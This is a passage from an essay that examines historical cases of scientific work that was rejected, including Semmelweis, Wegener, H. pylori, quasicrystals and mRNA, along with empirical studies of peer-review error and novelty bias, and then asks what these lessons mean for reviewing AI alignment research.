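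Lynøe and colleagues think this objection would have been hard to sustain if doctors had known modern statistics. They correct an apparent misprint in Semmelweis's figures, which give 912 births for February 1847 instead of 312. With that correction, mortality was 7.8% in the five months before the washing began and 3.0% in the seven months after. If each woman's risk had been independent of the others', the difference would be about six standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. But one patient could infect eleven others, so the risks weren't independent, and the ordinary calculation exaggerates the strength of the early evidence.

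The figures for 1848 were much better evidence because they covered a full year and both clinics. Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician from Strasbourg who had visited Semmelweis, published the First Clinic's yearly figures in April 1849. A Paris medical journal replied that the fall in deaths had followed the washing but might have had another cause. Semmelweis tried to meet this objection by infecting rabbits. Seven of nine developed changes like those in the women who had died, but a second round of experiments was inconclusive.

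The hospital continued hand-washing, at least in part, after Semmelweis lost his post in 1849. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, calculate that from then until the end of 1853, the First Clinic had 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's rate. A return to the 1846 mortality rate would have meant 2,208 more. His successor, Carl Braun, said he enforced the washing strictly. Lynøe and colleagues think the clinic continued it only half-heartedly, and point out that mortality reached 9.1% in 1854. The two accounts mostly cover different years, so both could be right.

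Braun objected to Semmelweis's theory. Semmelweis insisted that decaying matter was the only cause of childbed fever and eventually made this part of the disease's definition. Braun listed 30 possible causes and put infection from corpses 28th. Most doctors of the time thought a disease could have many causes, so Semmelweis's definition looked to them like a verbal trick. Braun could accept that washing prevented some cases while rejecting the claim that it addressed the cause of every case.

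Semmelweis didn't lecture on his discovery until 1850 and took about another ten years to publish his book. Publishing earlier would probably have helped but might not have been enough, because an accurate account already in print in 1849 didn't persuade the critics. Some writers blame the rejection of his work on flaws in his character, an explanation that *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* calls a myth. Doctors came to accept his work along with the germ theory of disease, more than thirty years after he introduced handwashing.

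### Wegener and continental drift

In 1912 Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and moved apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, similar fossils and rocks on continents now separated by oceans, and signs of ancient glaciers in places that are now warm. Geologists usually explained the fossils by supposing that sunken land bridges had once joined the continents. Wegener answered that continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor and couldn't sink into it.

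James Trefil describes Alfred Wegener as a leading German scientist whose book on continental drift was widely debated, contrary to the legend that he was an ignored outsider. But he was a meteorologist telling geologists that they had misread the history of the Earth.

In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes rejects the usual textbook explanation that geologists dismissed Wegener's theory of continental drift because nobody could say what moved the continents. Wegener's own suggestions, the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak, but she notes that other scientists soon offered better mechanisms. The British geologist Arthur Holmes, for example, argued that radioactive heat makes the rock beneath the continents circulate very slowly, carrying them along. Scientists now accept much the same explanation. Many geologists read Holmes, but opposition in the United States continued.

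Oreskes traces the American opposition to three earlier commitments:

- American geologists thought that a scientist should weigh several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have chosen his answer first and then looked for evidence.
- American surveyors had predicted local gravity very accurately by assuming that mountains stand high because the rock under them is less dense. Drift would have squeezed the crust and made it thicker in some places than in others, which contradicted their assumption.
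- Geologists used present conditions to interpret the past. If the continents had moved, the present arrangement was only one of many and a less reliable guide.

The second commitment was the most reasonable, since the surveyors' assumption worked. But another theory, that mountains float on thicker crust, could also explain their height. The surveyors had treated evidence that mountains float as evidence for their own version of the idea.

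Critics also had good grounds to attack Wegener's numbers. According to a 1934 newspaper report, Papers Past's *Wegener Theory*, he compared longitude measurements from 1823, 1870 and 1906 and concluded that Greenland was moving west by about 30 metres a year. Oreskes gives average speeds of 3 to 10 centimetres a year for the plates that carry the continents, so his estimate was hundreds of times too high. A mistake like that hurts a sound theory by making its author look careless and by leading others to run tests that the theory would fail even though it is true.

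At a conference in New York in 1926, experts attacked every part of Wegener's theory of continental drift. Discover's *Continental Drift* considers many of their criticisms valid, especially those of the forces he proposed. But *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the conference papers were too weak to justify rejecting every version of drift. Both can be right, because refuting a proposed mechanism does not refute the movement it was meant to explain.

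New evidence convinced most geologists that continents drift. In the 1950s, British geophysicists found that old rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Other researchers then proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Lava records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field occasionally reverses, so the sea floor should show matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. Surveys had confirmed this pattern by 1966, 54 years after Wegener first presented his theory.

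Modern peer review failed once near the end of this story, in 1963, when *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected a paper by Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist who was among the first to predict the stripes. *Nature* published the same idea later that year, in a paper by Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews. Morley lost much of the credit, but the rejections hardly delayed the science.

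### Marshall, Warren and the cause of ulcers

In 1982 Barry Marshall, a young doctor in Perth, and the pathologist Robin Warren examined stomach samples from 100 patients. All 13 patients with ulcers in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach, carried a curved bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Most specialists blamed ulcers on excess acid and thought nothing could live in the stomach's acid. The bacterium survives there by producing ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

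The Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling* quotes Marshall's later admission that specialists were never going to accept a revolution on the basis of 13 patients. The small sample was less of a problem than it sounds, because if half of all such patients carried the bacterium anyway, the chance of finding it in all 13 would be 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. But even a perfect correlation couldn't show that the bacterium caused the ulcers, because it might have thrived in damaged tissue. Many people also carried it without getting an ulcer.

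In 1983 the Australian gastroenterologists' society rejected Marshall and Warren's report for its annual meeting, though it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions. Its reviewers had ranked work that later won a Nobel Prize in the bottom sixth. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published the pair's letters that year and their full paper in 1984.

Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach. This showed that the bacterium could make a healthy person ill but didn't settle what caused ulcers, although many retellings say that he got an ulcer and was proved right. A trial that he, Warren and colleagues published in 1988 was much stronger evidence. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of the patients who still had the bacterium after treatment, but in only 21% of those who had got rid of it.

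A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection in 1994, eleven years after the first letters and six after the trial. This was fairly quick for a theory that overturned standard treatment and needed long clinical studies. Walter Peterson, a former sceptic, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot". Marshall's manner may have put off some colleagues, but they also had reason to wait for a trial.

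Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy* discusses an earlier and much less fortunate doctor, John Lykoudis, who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in Greece in 1958. The authorities fined him, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper. He had neither identified a bacterium nor run a controlled trial, so reviewers had no good way to distinguish him from the many doctors who sincerely believed in useless treatments.

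### Shechtman's quasicrystals

In April 1982 the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons formed a pattern of sharp spots, which normally means the atoms are arranged in a regular crystal. But the pattern looked the same after a fifth of a turn, a symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible.

Textbooks defined a crystal as a structure that repeats at regular intervals, which can't have fivefold symmetry. A rotation that leaves such a structure unchanged must carry each repeating point to another one. The matrix for that rotation, in units of the structure's own steps, therefore has only whole-number entries, and its diagonal entries add up to a whole number. For a rotation by θ, that sum is always 1 + 2 cos θ. It is a whole number for 60°, 90°, 120° and 180°, but for 72°, a fifth of a turn,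 it is about 1.618.

The theorem is correct, but crystallographers wrongly assumed that only repeating structures produce sharp spots. The mathematician Roger Penrose had already found tilings that cover a floor in an orderly way without ever repeating, and Shechtman's alloy had a similar structure in three dimensions.

The head of Shechtman's research group asked him to leave. In 1984 the *Journal of Applied Physics* rejected a paper by Shechtman and Ilan Blech on the ground that it wouldn't interest physicists. Sceptics reasonably suggested that he had seen several ordinary crystals grown together at angles that imitate fivefold symmetry. Shechtman had looked for such clusters and found none, but Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, defended that explanation until his death in 1994.

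Shechtman's result gained acceptance sooner than Pauling's hostility suggests. *Physical Review Letters* published a shorter paper by Shechtman, Blech and two colleagues in November 1984, about five weeks after they submitted it and two and a half years after Shechtman's discovery. Laboratories around the world soon reproduced the result. By 1987 others had grown samples large enough to examine with X-rays, which most crystallographers trusted more than electrons. In 1992, about ten years after the discovery, the International Union of Crystallography changed its definition of a crystal so that the structure no longer had to repeat.

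### Karikó and the cost of losing a grant

Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. The biochemist Katalin Karikó began trying to turn it into a medicine at the University of Pennsylvania in about 1990. Funders repeatedly rejected her grant applications, and the university demoted her in 1995.

The funders' doubts were reasonable. Messenger RNA breaks down quickly, is hard to get into cells and, as Karikó found, provokes severe inflammation. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman showed how to avoid much of the inflammation by replacing uridine, one of the four building blocks of mRNA, with a slightly different molecule. By Karikó's account, *Nature* rejected the paper as an incremental contribution. *Immunity* published it the same year.

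Fifteen years later, two companies used modified mRNA in vaccines against Covid-19, and in 2023 Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize. Karikó was not the only person who believed in mRNA, though popular accounts often say she was. Others had worked on it since at least 1990, and other researchers developed the tiny fat particles the vaccines needed to carry the mRNA into cells. Not everyone overlooked the 2005 paper. Moderna, which made one of the vaccines, was founded in 2010 to develop medicines from modified mRNA.

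Reviewers who rejected Karikó's proposals in the 1990s couldn't have known what she would find in 2005. Whether they made a mistake depends on how much a funder should risk on an unlikely idea, the question Gillies raised about research assessment. The journal's rejection did little harm because another journal took the paper within months, but the lost grants could have ended the work. Karikó continued only because colleagues in other departments gave her laboratory space. If she had given up, her work would not appear on any list of wrongly rejected research.

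### Cold fusion

The chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons could once have told a similar story. On 23 March 1989 they announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought a chemical reaction could produce. The *Journal of Electroanalytical Chemistry* received their paper on 13 March and published it on 10 April. They also submitted a paper to *Nature* but withdrew it after the reviewers asked for more information.

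Physicists had a strong theoretical objection. Each fusion of two deuterium nuclei releases about 3.65 million electron volts on average, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions per second. About half of these should emit a neutron, and that much radiation would have killed anyone near the jar. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer neutrons. Their supporters replied that an unknown kind of fusion must be occurring.

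As in Shechtman's dispute with the crystallographers, established scientists said that cold fusion was impossible, and its proponents said that the theory must be incomplete. Unlike Shechtman's result, cold fusion didn't hold up when others repeated the experiments. Several leading laboratories found no excess heat, and in November 1989 a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence wasn't convincing. Thirty years later, a team funded by Google tried again and also found no evidence of it.

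The journal's false acceptance did limited damage because so many laboratories could check the claim within months. Checking it still took them a great deal of work, and the state of Utah set aside about $5 million for cold fusion research.

The case is also a warning against treating rejection as a sign of genius. Suppose that 1% of radical claims are valid, and that experts dismiss 90% of the valid ones and 99% of the rest. A dismissed radical claim then has about a 0.9% chance of being valid, so dismissal slightly lowers the odds even when experts miss most of the valid claims.

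### Barber, Stent and the list of causes

The sociologist Bernard Barber tried to sort such cases in "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery", which *Science* published in 1961. He wanted to show that scientists themselves resist new ideas, whereas people usually blamed religion or politics. He attributed scientists' resistance partly to their beliefs, such as accepted theories and preferences for certain methods, and partly to social factors, including an author's low standing, specialists' distrust of outsiders, rival schools and the authority of older scientists.

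Barber reports that Lord Rayleigh once submitted a paper to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, and his name somehow went missing from it. The committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

*Obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides that cites Barber, suggests that scientists form their view of a field by about the age of 30 and then naturally reject ideas that don't fit, much as people find it harder to learn a new language after childhood. The claim rests on an analogy rather than a finding, and Marshall's critics changed their minds within about a decade, too quickly for a new generation to have replaced them.

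In *Scientific American* in 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to generally accepted knowledge. One of his examples was Polanyi's theory of adsorption. Stent thought scientists were often right to set such work aside, because they had no way to use it.

A premature rejection is a false rejection that happens because reviewers can't yet connect sound work to accepted theory, methods or standards. Semmelweis's case fits well, since nobody before germ theory could explain how a trace of matter under a fingernail might kill a healthy woman. Wegener's fits less well because Holmes had connected continental drift to known physics by about 1930, so the lack of a connection can't explain the next three decades of rejection. Some historians do think that Wegener was ahead of his time, and Pellegrini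 (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, quotes one who says that such discoveries almost always meet neglect or overwhelming opposition.

These cases also had causes that neither Barber nor Stent covers. Semmelweis and Wegener gave their critics bad numbers or exaggerated claims to attack, and Karikó ran out of money before she had a result. The table lists all the causes, with a judgement about each one in alignment research.

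| Cause of the rejection | Clearest case | Present in alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The work contradicts an accepted theory or definition | Shechtman | Rarely, except in neighbouring disciplines |
| Nothing yet connects it to accepted knowledge | Semmelweis | Often, for arguments about future systems |
| It uses a method that the profession distrusts | Wegener | Yes |
| The author has little standing | Waterston | Yes, where reviewers see names |
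| Errors or exaggeration hide a sound idea | Semmelweis and Wegener | Probably |
| The early evidence fits more than one explanation | Marshall and Warren | Yes |
| The researcher can't get money or a post | Karikó | Yes |

### How far the causes carry over to alignment

Alignment has no settled theory for a new paper to contradict. A reviewer who finds a conceptual argument implausible usually can't say exactly what it violates, as a crystallographer could tell Shechtman which theorem his result seemed to violate. Without a settled theory, Stent's test is also hard to apply, because someone must first decide what counts as accepted knowledge, and the professors and advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers didn't agree on that.

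A settled theory matters more when a paper goes to a neighbouring discipline. Schwarz thought that functional decision theory gave absurd advice, but he set this aside and assessed how well the paper defended the theory. Thomson did something similar for Maxwell. An editor can prompt every reviewer to do this by asking separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the argument deserves readers.

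Disputes about method are probably a greater danger. American geologists distrusted a theory that came before its evidence, and many machine learning reviewers distrust a claim that comes without an experiment. Both preferences keep out a lot of bad work. They also count against a sound argument about systems nobody has built yet, because its author can't supply the evidence reviewers want.

Whether an unknown author faces Waterston's problem depends on the venue. Conferences with double-blind review hide authors' names, at least from reviewers who haven't seen the preprint, whereas forums and the Alignment Journal show them. Rayleigh's advice to begin with modest, easily judged papers would steer new alignment researchers towards whatever is easiest to measure. Unlike Waterston, they can post a preprint, so a rejected paper is unlikely to be lost in an archive.

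Exaggeration is the cause of dismissal that authors can do most about. Suppose a team claims that its method reveals whether any model is lying. A reviewer who finds one model that evades it may dismiss the whole paper, much as doctors who knew of other causes of fever dismissed Semmelweis's theory. If the team claims only that the method works on certain models under certain conditions, the same counterexample limits the result but doesn't refute it.

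Researchers who struggle to get grants, as Karikó did, may have a harder time in alignment than in biomedicine, because alignment has fewer funders and many of them consult the same people. A researcher whose ideas those people all find unpromising has few other places to apply.

Several of these disputes ended when sceptics accepted the results of a test. Disputes over experiments on existing language models can end the same way if other teams have access to the models. Claims about how a much more capable system would behave may remain untested until someone builds it, and by then the warning may come too late. Long delays are harmful even for testable claims, since the ten years that crystallographers took to change a definition would cover many generations of AI models.

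Braun thought Semmelweis was wrong about the cause of childbed fever but still made his students wash their hands, because washing was easy and might save lives. An AI company could likewise adopt an easy safeguard based on a theory that reviewers still doubt. It would need stronger evidence for the theory before adopting a more burdensome safeguard, such as delaying a model for a year.

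## How often good work is rejected

Stories like those of Wegener, Shechtman and Karikó can't show how often experts reject valuable work. People rarely tell stories about bad papers that were rejected, and hardly anyone hears about good work whose author gave up.

It is also easy to confuse the share of rejected papers that were valuable with the share of valuable papers that reviewers rejected. Suppose two fields each receive 10,000 papers, of which 500 are valuable, and each rejects 7,000:

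| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable papers accepted | 480 | 200 |
| Valuable papers rejected, later famous | 20 | 20 |
| Valuable papers rejected, then forgotten | 0 | 280 |
| Share of valuable papers rejected | 4% | 60% |
| Share of rejected papers that were valuable | 0.3% | 4.3% |

A historian who looks for famous rejections will find 20 in each field, even though reviewers in Field B reject valuable papers 15 times as often. Even in Field B, more than 95% of rejected papers deserved rejection.

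### Nobel laureates and leading economists

In *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, Campanario (2009) searched laureates' autobiographies, Nobel lectures and other first-hand accounts. He found 24 science laureates whose prize-winning work had met resistance from editors or reviewers. Some of these rejections look like clear misjudgements. *Physical Review Letters* turned down John Polanyi's paper on a new class of lasers for lacking scientific interest, and another journal published it unchanged. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected an early report on the polymerase chain reaction, which became the most widely used method for analysing DNA.

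Other rejections reflect less badly on the journals. *Nature* declined Hans Krebs's first paper on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells obtain energy, because it already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks, but it offered to keep his until there was room. *Physical Review Letters* rejected Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect because a reviewer had found mistakes in it.

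The 24 were less than 5% of the more than 500 people who had won the three science prizes by then. That percentage means little, because Campanario could find only the cases that laureates chose to describe, and many early laureates published before journals routinely used outside reviewers. He warns that his sample isn't systematic and that nobody should generalise from it.

For *How Are the Mighty Fallen* (1994), Gans and Shepherd asked more than 140 leading economists, including every living winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, to describe their papers that journals had rejected. More than 60% replied. Most of those who replied had had papers rejected, often many, and some of the rejected papers had become classics. Paul Krugman thanked Gans and Shepherd for the chance "to let off a bit of steam", which suggests that economists with a grievance had more reason to reply.

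The result would be unsurprising even if everyone had replied. An economist who submits 50 papers, each with a 10% chance of rejection, has a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of at least one rejection. To estimate an error rate, Gans and Shepherd would have needed to count all the papers submitted by these economists and by less successful ones.

### Following manuscripts from submission

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, studied 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet*. The journals accepted 62. Siler and colleagues looked for the rejected manuscripts in other journals and compared citations for the 808 papers in their data that were eventually published.

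The journals' decisions were sensible on the whole. Papers with lower reviewer scores later drew fewer citations, and papers rejected without review drew fewer than those rejected after review. But the journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

This sounds worse than it is, because the journals accepted so few papers. If they had chosen 62 of the 808 at random, they would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. They also desk-rejected 77% of all manuscripts at least once, so desk-rejecting 12 of these 14 was not far from their usual rate. Still, the result suggests that they had little skill at spotting the most influential papers. If they had been three times as likely to accept one of these as an average paper, the chance of missing all 14 would have been below 3%.

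Some of the 14 rejections may have been reasonable. A clinical journal can reject an excellent biotechnology paper because the journal's readers are doctors, and authors may have improved their papers before submitting them elsewhere.

A much larger study had more favourable results. Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, surveyed authors who had published in 146 ecology journals and obtained usable histories of 10,580 manuscripts. About 65% appeared in the first journal their authors tried. Of the rejected manuscripts that moved to a journal with a lower impact factor (how often its recent papers are cited, on average), only 3.8% were cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

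Paine and Fox call this a low error rate, but it is the share of rejected papers that did well, not the share of good papers that journals rejected. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and accepts 100. About 50 of those will be above its median. If 3.8% of the other 900 would also have been above it, the journal has rejected 34 of the 84 papers that met this standard, or about 40%. At the same 3.8%, a journal that accepts half of its submissions would have rejected only 7% of the papers that met the standard. Bornmann and Daniel (2010) note more generally in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication* that nobody can judge a journal's choices without knowing how many submissions were suitable and how many it accepted.

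The 3.8% is also probably too low. Researchers tend to cite papers in prominent journals more, so a paper that moves to a less prominent one tends to get fewer citations. Paine and Fox also found that 9.2% of rejected manuscripts ended up among the most cited tenth of papers in the journal that finally published them. This is less reassuring than it looks, because about 10% of all papers do so by definition, which means the rejected ones did almost as well as the others there.

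A small specialist venue may be a better comparison for alignment. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* follows papers rejected by the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation*. Those later published in other journals averaged 13.7 citations, against 34.4 for the journal's own articles. But 57% of them moved to journals with a higher impact factor, and 38% of that group, or at least a fifth of all the rejected papers published elsewhere, were cited more than the original journal's average. Some of those citations may come from the new journals' larger readership, the same effect that worked against rejected papers in ecology.

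None of these studies can measure the value of work that never appeared. About a fifth of the manuscripts rejected by the three medical journals disappeared or changed beyond recognition. In *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, 88 of 331 rejected papers didn't appear elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't trace some of the rejected NeurIPS papers. Most of the missing work was probably weak, but any good papers among it were lost.

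### Whether reviewers punish novelty

A low average error rate could hide a much higher one for unusual papers. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a grant competition at a leading medical research university. The researchers recruited 142 faculty members and randomly assigned them to judge 150 proposals, with about 14 assessments per proposal. They measured each proposal's novelty by checking which pairs of its standard medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers.

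In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of this penalty. The evidence suggested that evaluators were limited by the information they had, rather than trying to protect their own interests.

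The evaluators were also harsher on proposals closer to their own expertise. As Foss (2014) notes in *Evaluating New Ideas*, this contradicts the folklore that reviewers favour their own discipline. This finding is fairly secure because evaluators were randomly assigned, so near and distant specialists judged the same proposals. The novelty penalty is less secure, since nobody can assign novelty at random and the unusual proposals may have been weaker. Boudreau and colleagues tried to control for quality, but they couldn't compare the evaluations with what every project would have produced.

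Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied published papers. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to less likely combinations. According to their summary on Social Science Space, highly novel papers appeared in journals whose impact factor was 18% lower than for comparable papers. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to become more likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited.

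Novel papers also drew more citations from other fields but not from their own, so reviewers from a single discipline may miss much of their value. However, Wang and colleagues had no data on rejections, so they couldn't tell whether journals had turned these papers away or the authors had sent them to less prominent journals in the first place.

The best evidence on the other side comes from journal submissions. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained records from 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and analysed about 27,000 manuscripts. They too looked at pairs of journals in each reference list, but asked how unusual a pair was, not whether it was new. They compared how often two journals appeared together with how often this would happen if researchers cited at random:

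*z* = (actual number − expected number) / standard deviation

If two journals appear together in 40 reference lists, and random citing would average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the pair scores −3 and counts as unusual. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a manuscript's novelty by its most unusual pairs and its conventionality by its median pair, so a manuscript could score highly on both.

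Journals accepted 32% of manuscripts on average. They accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. Unusual combinations therefore improved a manuscript's chances, but building on familiar work improved them much more. *Cell*, one of the most selective journals in biology, instead favoured less conventional work.

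The preference for novelty came mostly from editors. Across the journals, reviewers' recommendations hardly varied with a manuscript's novelty. Among manuscripts that reviewers liked equally, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. An area chair at a conference could use the same discretion to accept an unusual paper that would otherwise be rejected.

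The data have a serious gap because Teplitskiy and colleagues mostly had to calculate novelty from published versions. Their analysis left out about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected. Suppose journals accept 200 of 1,000 ordinary papers and 200 of 1,000 novel ones. If researchers can trace half of the rejected ordinary papers but only 39% of the rejected novel ones, the acceptance rates would appear to be 33% and 39%. That difference would be enough to create the whole advantage for novel papers. However, Teplitskiy and colleagues found similar results for the *Cell* papers whose original manuscripts they had, and they think severe bias is unlikely.

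Novel work that isn't rejected can still be delayed. Information Matters' *higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which draws on about 700,000 publications, reports that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What it covers | What counts as novel | How novel work fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Grant proposals | New pairs of medical keywords | Lower rankings |
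| Wang and colleagues | Published papers | New pairs of cited journals | Less prominent journals, slower recognition |
| Teplitskiy and colleagues | Journal submissions | Unusual pairs of cited journals | More acceptances, especially by editors |

One likely reason for the disagreement is that a proposal has no results yet. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers reject surprising proposals but accept surprising papers. For example, a reviewer might give a surprising idea a 10% chance of being right and refuse to fund it. If the finished paper reports results that are 20 times as likely when the idea is right as when it is wrong, the same reviewer should raise that estimate to 69%.

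In 1980, reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health rejected the geneticist Mario Capecchi's proposal to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells because they thought the chance of success was vanishingly small. When he returned in 1984 with evidence that it worked, they wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Campanario cites this among cases of scepticism towards future Nobel laureates.

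Capecchi kept going after his rejection, but Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the proposals that funders reject. Li and Agha found that better-scored proposals produced more publications and citations, but they studied only funded projects, which all had good scores. They couldn't see what the rejected projects would have achieved, so their finding doesn't settle whether funders reject the right ones.

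An alignment experiment on an existing model can start as a doubtful proposal and end with a convincing result, as Capecchi's work did, but a conceptual argument about future systems often can't. Reviewers may therefore be as sceptical of a finished conceptual paper as they would be of a grant proposal, and the favourable evidence from journals applies least to this kind of work.

The measures also miss an important kind of novelty, because a paper that overturns a theory can still cite the usual journals and so seem conventional. A routine method applied to an unfamiliar subject, meanwhile, will seem novel. Shechtman's result contradicted the definition of a crystal, but a paper on it could have cited ordinary crystallography journals. So Teplitskiy and colleagues' results don't show that journals welcome papers that contradict their reviewers' beliefs. A measure based on journals also fits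 alignment papers poorly, because they often cite preprints and forum posts.

When reviewers score novelty, they may partly be rewarding topics that are currently popular. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) finds that reviewers gave higher scores for empirical novelty to papers with a larger share of recent references, while the effect on technical novelty was negligible. Favoring popular topics would count against an author who revives a neglected idea.

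The way authors present their work may also affect how reviewers judge it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, analysed 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* and their reviews. Promotional language was associated with more disagreement about novelty when a paper was moderately novel, but not much more when it was very novel or hardly novel. The journal had accepted all the papers, so the study can't show whether promotional language helps authors avoid rejection.

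### When a leading scientist dies

Some researchers may never submit unusual work because they expect the leaders of their field to dislike it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin looked for signs of this by comparing the narrow fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leaders were still alive.

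After a scientist's death, former collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

This doesn't prove that the dead scientists had been blocking good papers. Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that these scientists had kept outsiders away by directly controlling journals or grants. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader, and they were slower to enter fields where the leader's collaborators formed a close group or held influential positions. Newcomers may also have gained some citations because the leader's death freed up attention.

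Something similar could happen in alignment, where a few senior researchers advise funders, edit the new journal and shape discussion on the forums. If their influence keeps outsiders away, even a complete record of rejections would leave out the work those outsiders would otherwise have done.

### What a study of alignment would need

A study of false rejections in alignment would need to start with a complete list of submissions and decisions. ICLR already makes most of this possible by keeping rejected papers and their reviews online. Researchers could pick out the alignment papers without looking at the decisions, then follow them all, including the withdrawn ones. They could compile a similar record from the Alignment Journal's public list of submissions. Forum moderators and, most importantly, funders would have to share their private records.

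The study would also need a measure of worth other than citations, suited to the type of work:

- for an experiment, whether other teams can reproduce it and whether the result holds for later models
- for a safety method, whether it catches real failures when developers use it
- for a theorem, whether the proof is correct and later work relies on it
- for a conceptual argument, whether specialists still find it sound and whether any of its predictions have come true.

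The organisers should choose these measures before they see the results. Otherwise they could probably find some standard by which any rejected paper they liked was a success. They would also have to allow for the harm done by rejection, since other teams are less likely to reproduce or use a paper they haven't heard of. They could do this by pairing accepted and rejected papers with similar review scores and paying a team to test both.

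The sample would have to be large. If the organisers followed 300 rejected papers and found 15 valuable ones, their best estimate would be that 5% of rejected papers are valuable, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. They would also need to follow accepted papers to learn what share of the valuable work reviewers had rejected.

Timing is a harder problem. Wang and colleagues' results suggest waiting at least nine years, which would limit the study to the earliest ICLR rounds with public records. Those rounds were much smaller than today's and contained few alignment papers. Recent rounds contain many more, but those papers' theories and predictions have had little time to prove right or wrong. The organisers could start with recent experimental papers, whose results other teams can test now, and return to the conceptual papers later.

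## Review designs meant to reduce premature rejection

Journals, conferences and funders have tried many ways to reject good work less often, usually without knowing how much of it they reject. Each design addresses particular causes of false rejection. A lottery, for example, can help a researcher whose reviewers disagree about a proposal, but not one whose reviewers all misunderstand it.

### Judging soundness but not importance

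*PLOS ONE*, an open-access journal that began publishing in 2006, asks reviewers whether a study is technically sound and whether the data support its conclusions, but not whether it is important. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022, similarly asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested.

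This policy would have removed the stated grounds for rejecting Shechtman's paper on quasicrystals and Karikó's on modified mRNA. It wouldn't have helped Waterston, whose reviewer thought his theory was nonsense.

The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives some indirect support to the policy of not asking reviewers to judge a paper's worth. Its two committees seldom disagreed about outright errors, so reviewers under this policy should have less to disagree about. But a reviewer who finds a paper dull can still call its evidence unconvincing, and the experiment didn't test whether reviewers can judge a paper's evidence separately from its worth.

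The main drawback is that readers have more papers to sort through. *PLOS ONE* accepted roughly 70% of submissions in its early years and published more than 30,000 papers in 2013. A journal of that size is also hard to police. In 2022 Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn research, said that *PLOS ONE* would retract more than 100 papers because of manipulated peer review. To help readers, TMLR awards certifications to some accepted papers, so its editors can highlight important work without rejecting the rest.

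Alignment researchers already publish in TMLR, which has accepted, for example, a survey by Stephen Casper and colleagues of the limitations of training language models with human feedback. TMLR would also suit the paper on detecting deception, which could make a modest claim about one language model without the broader theory that the Alignment Journal wants. The policy helps less with conceptual arguments about future systems, because reviewers often disagree about whether those arguments are sound.

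### Publishing the reviews without a decision

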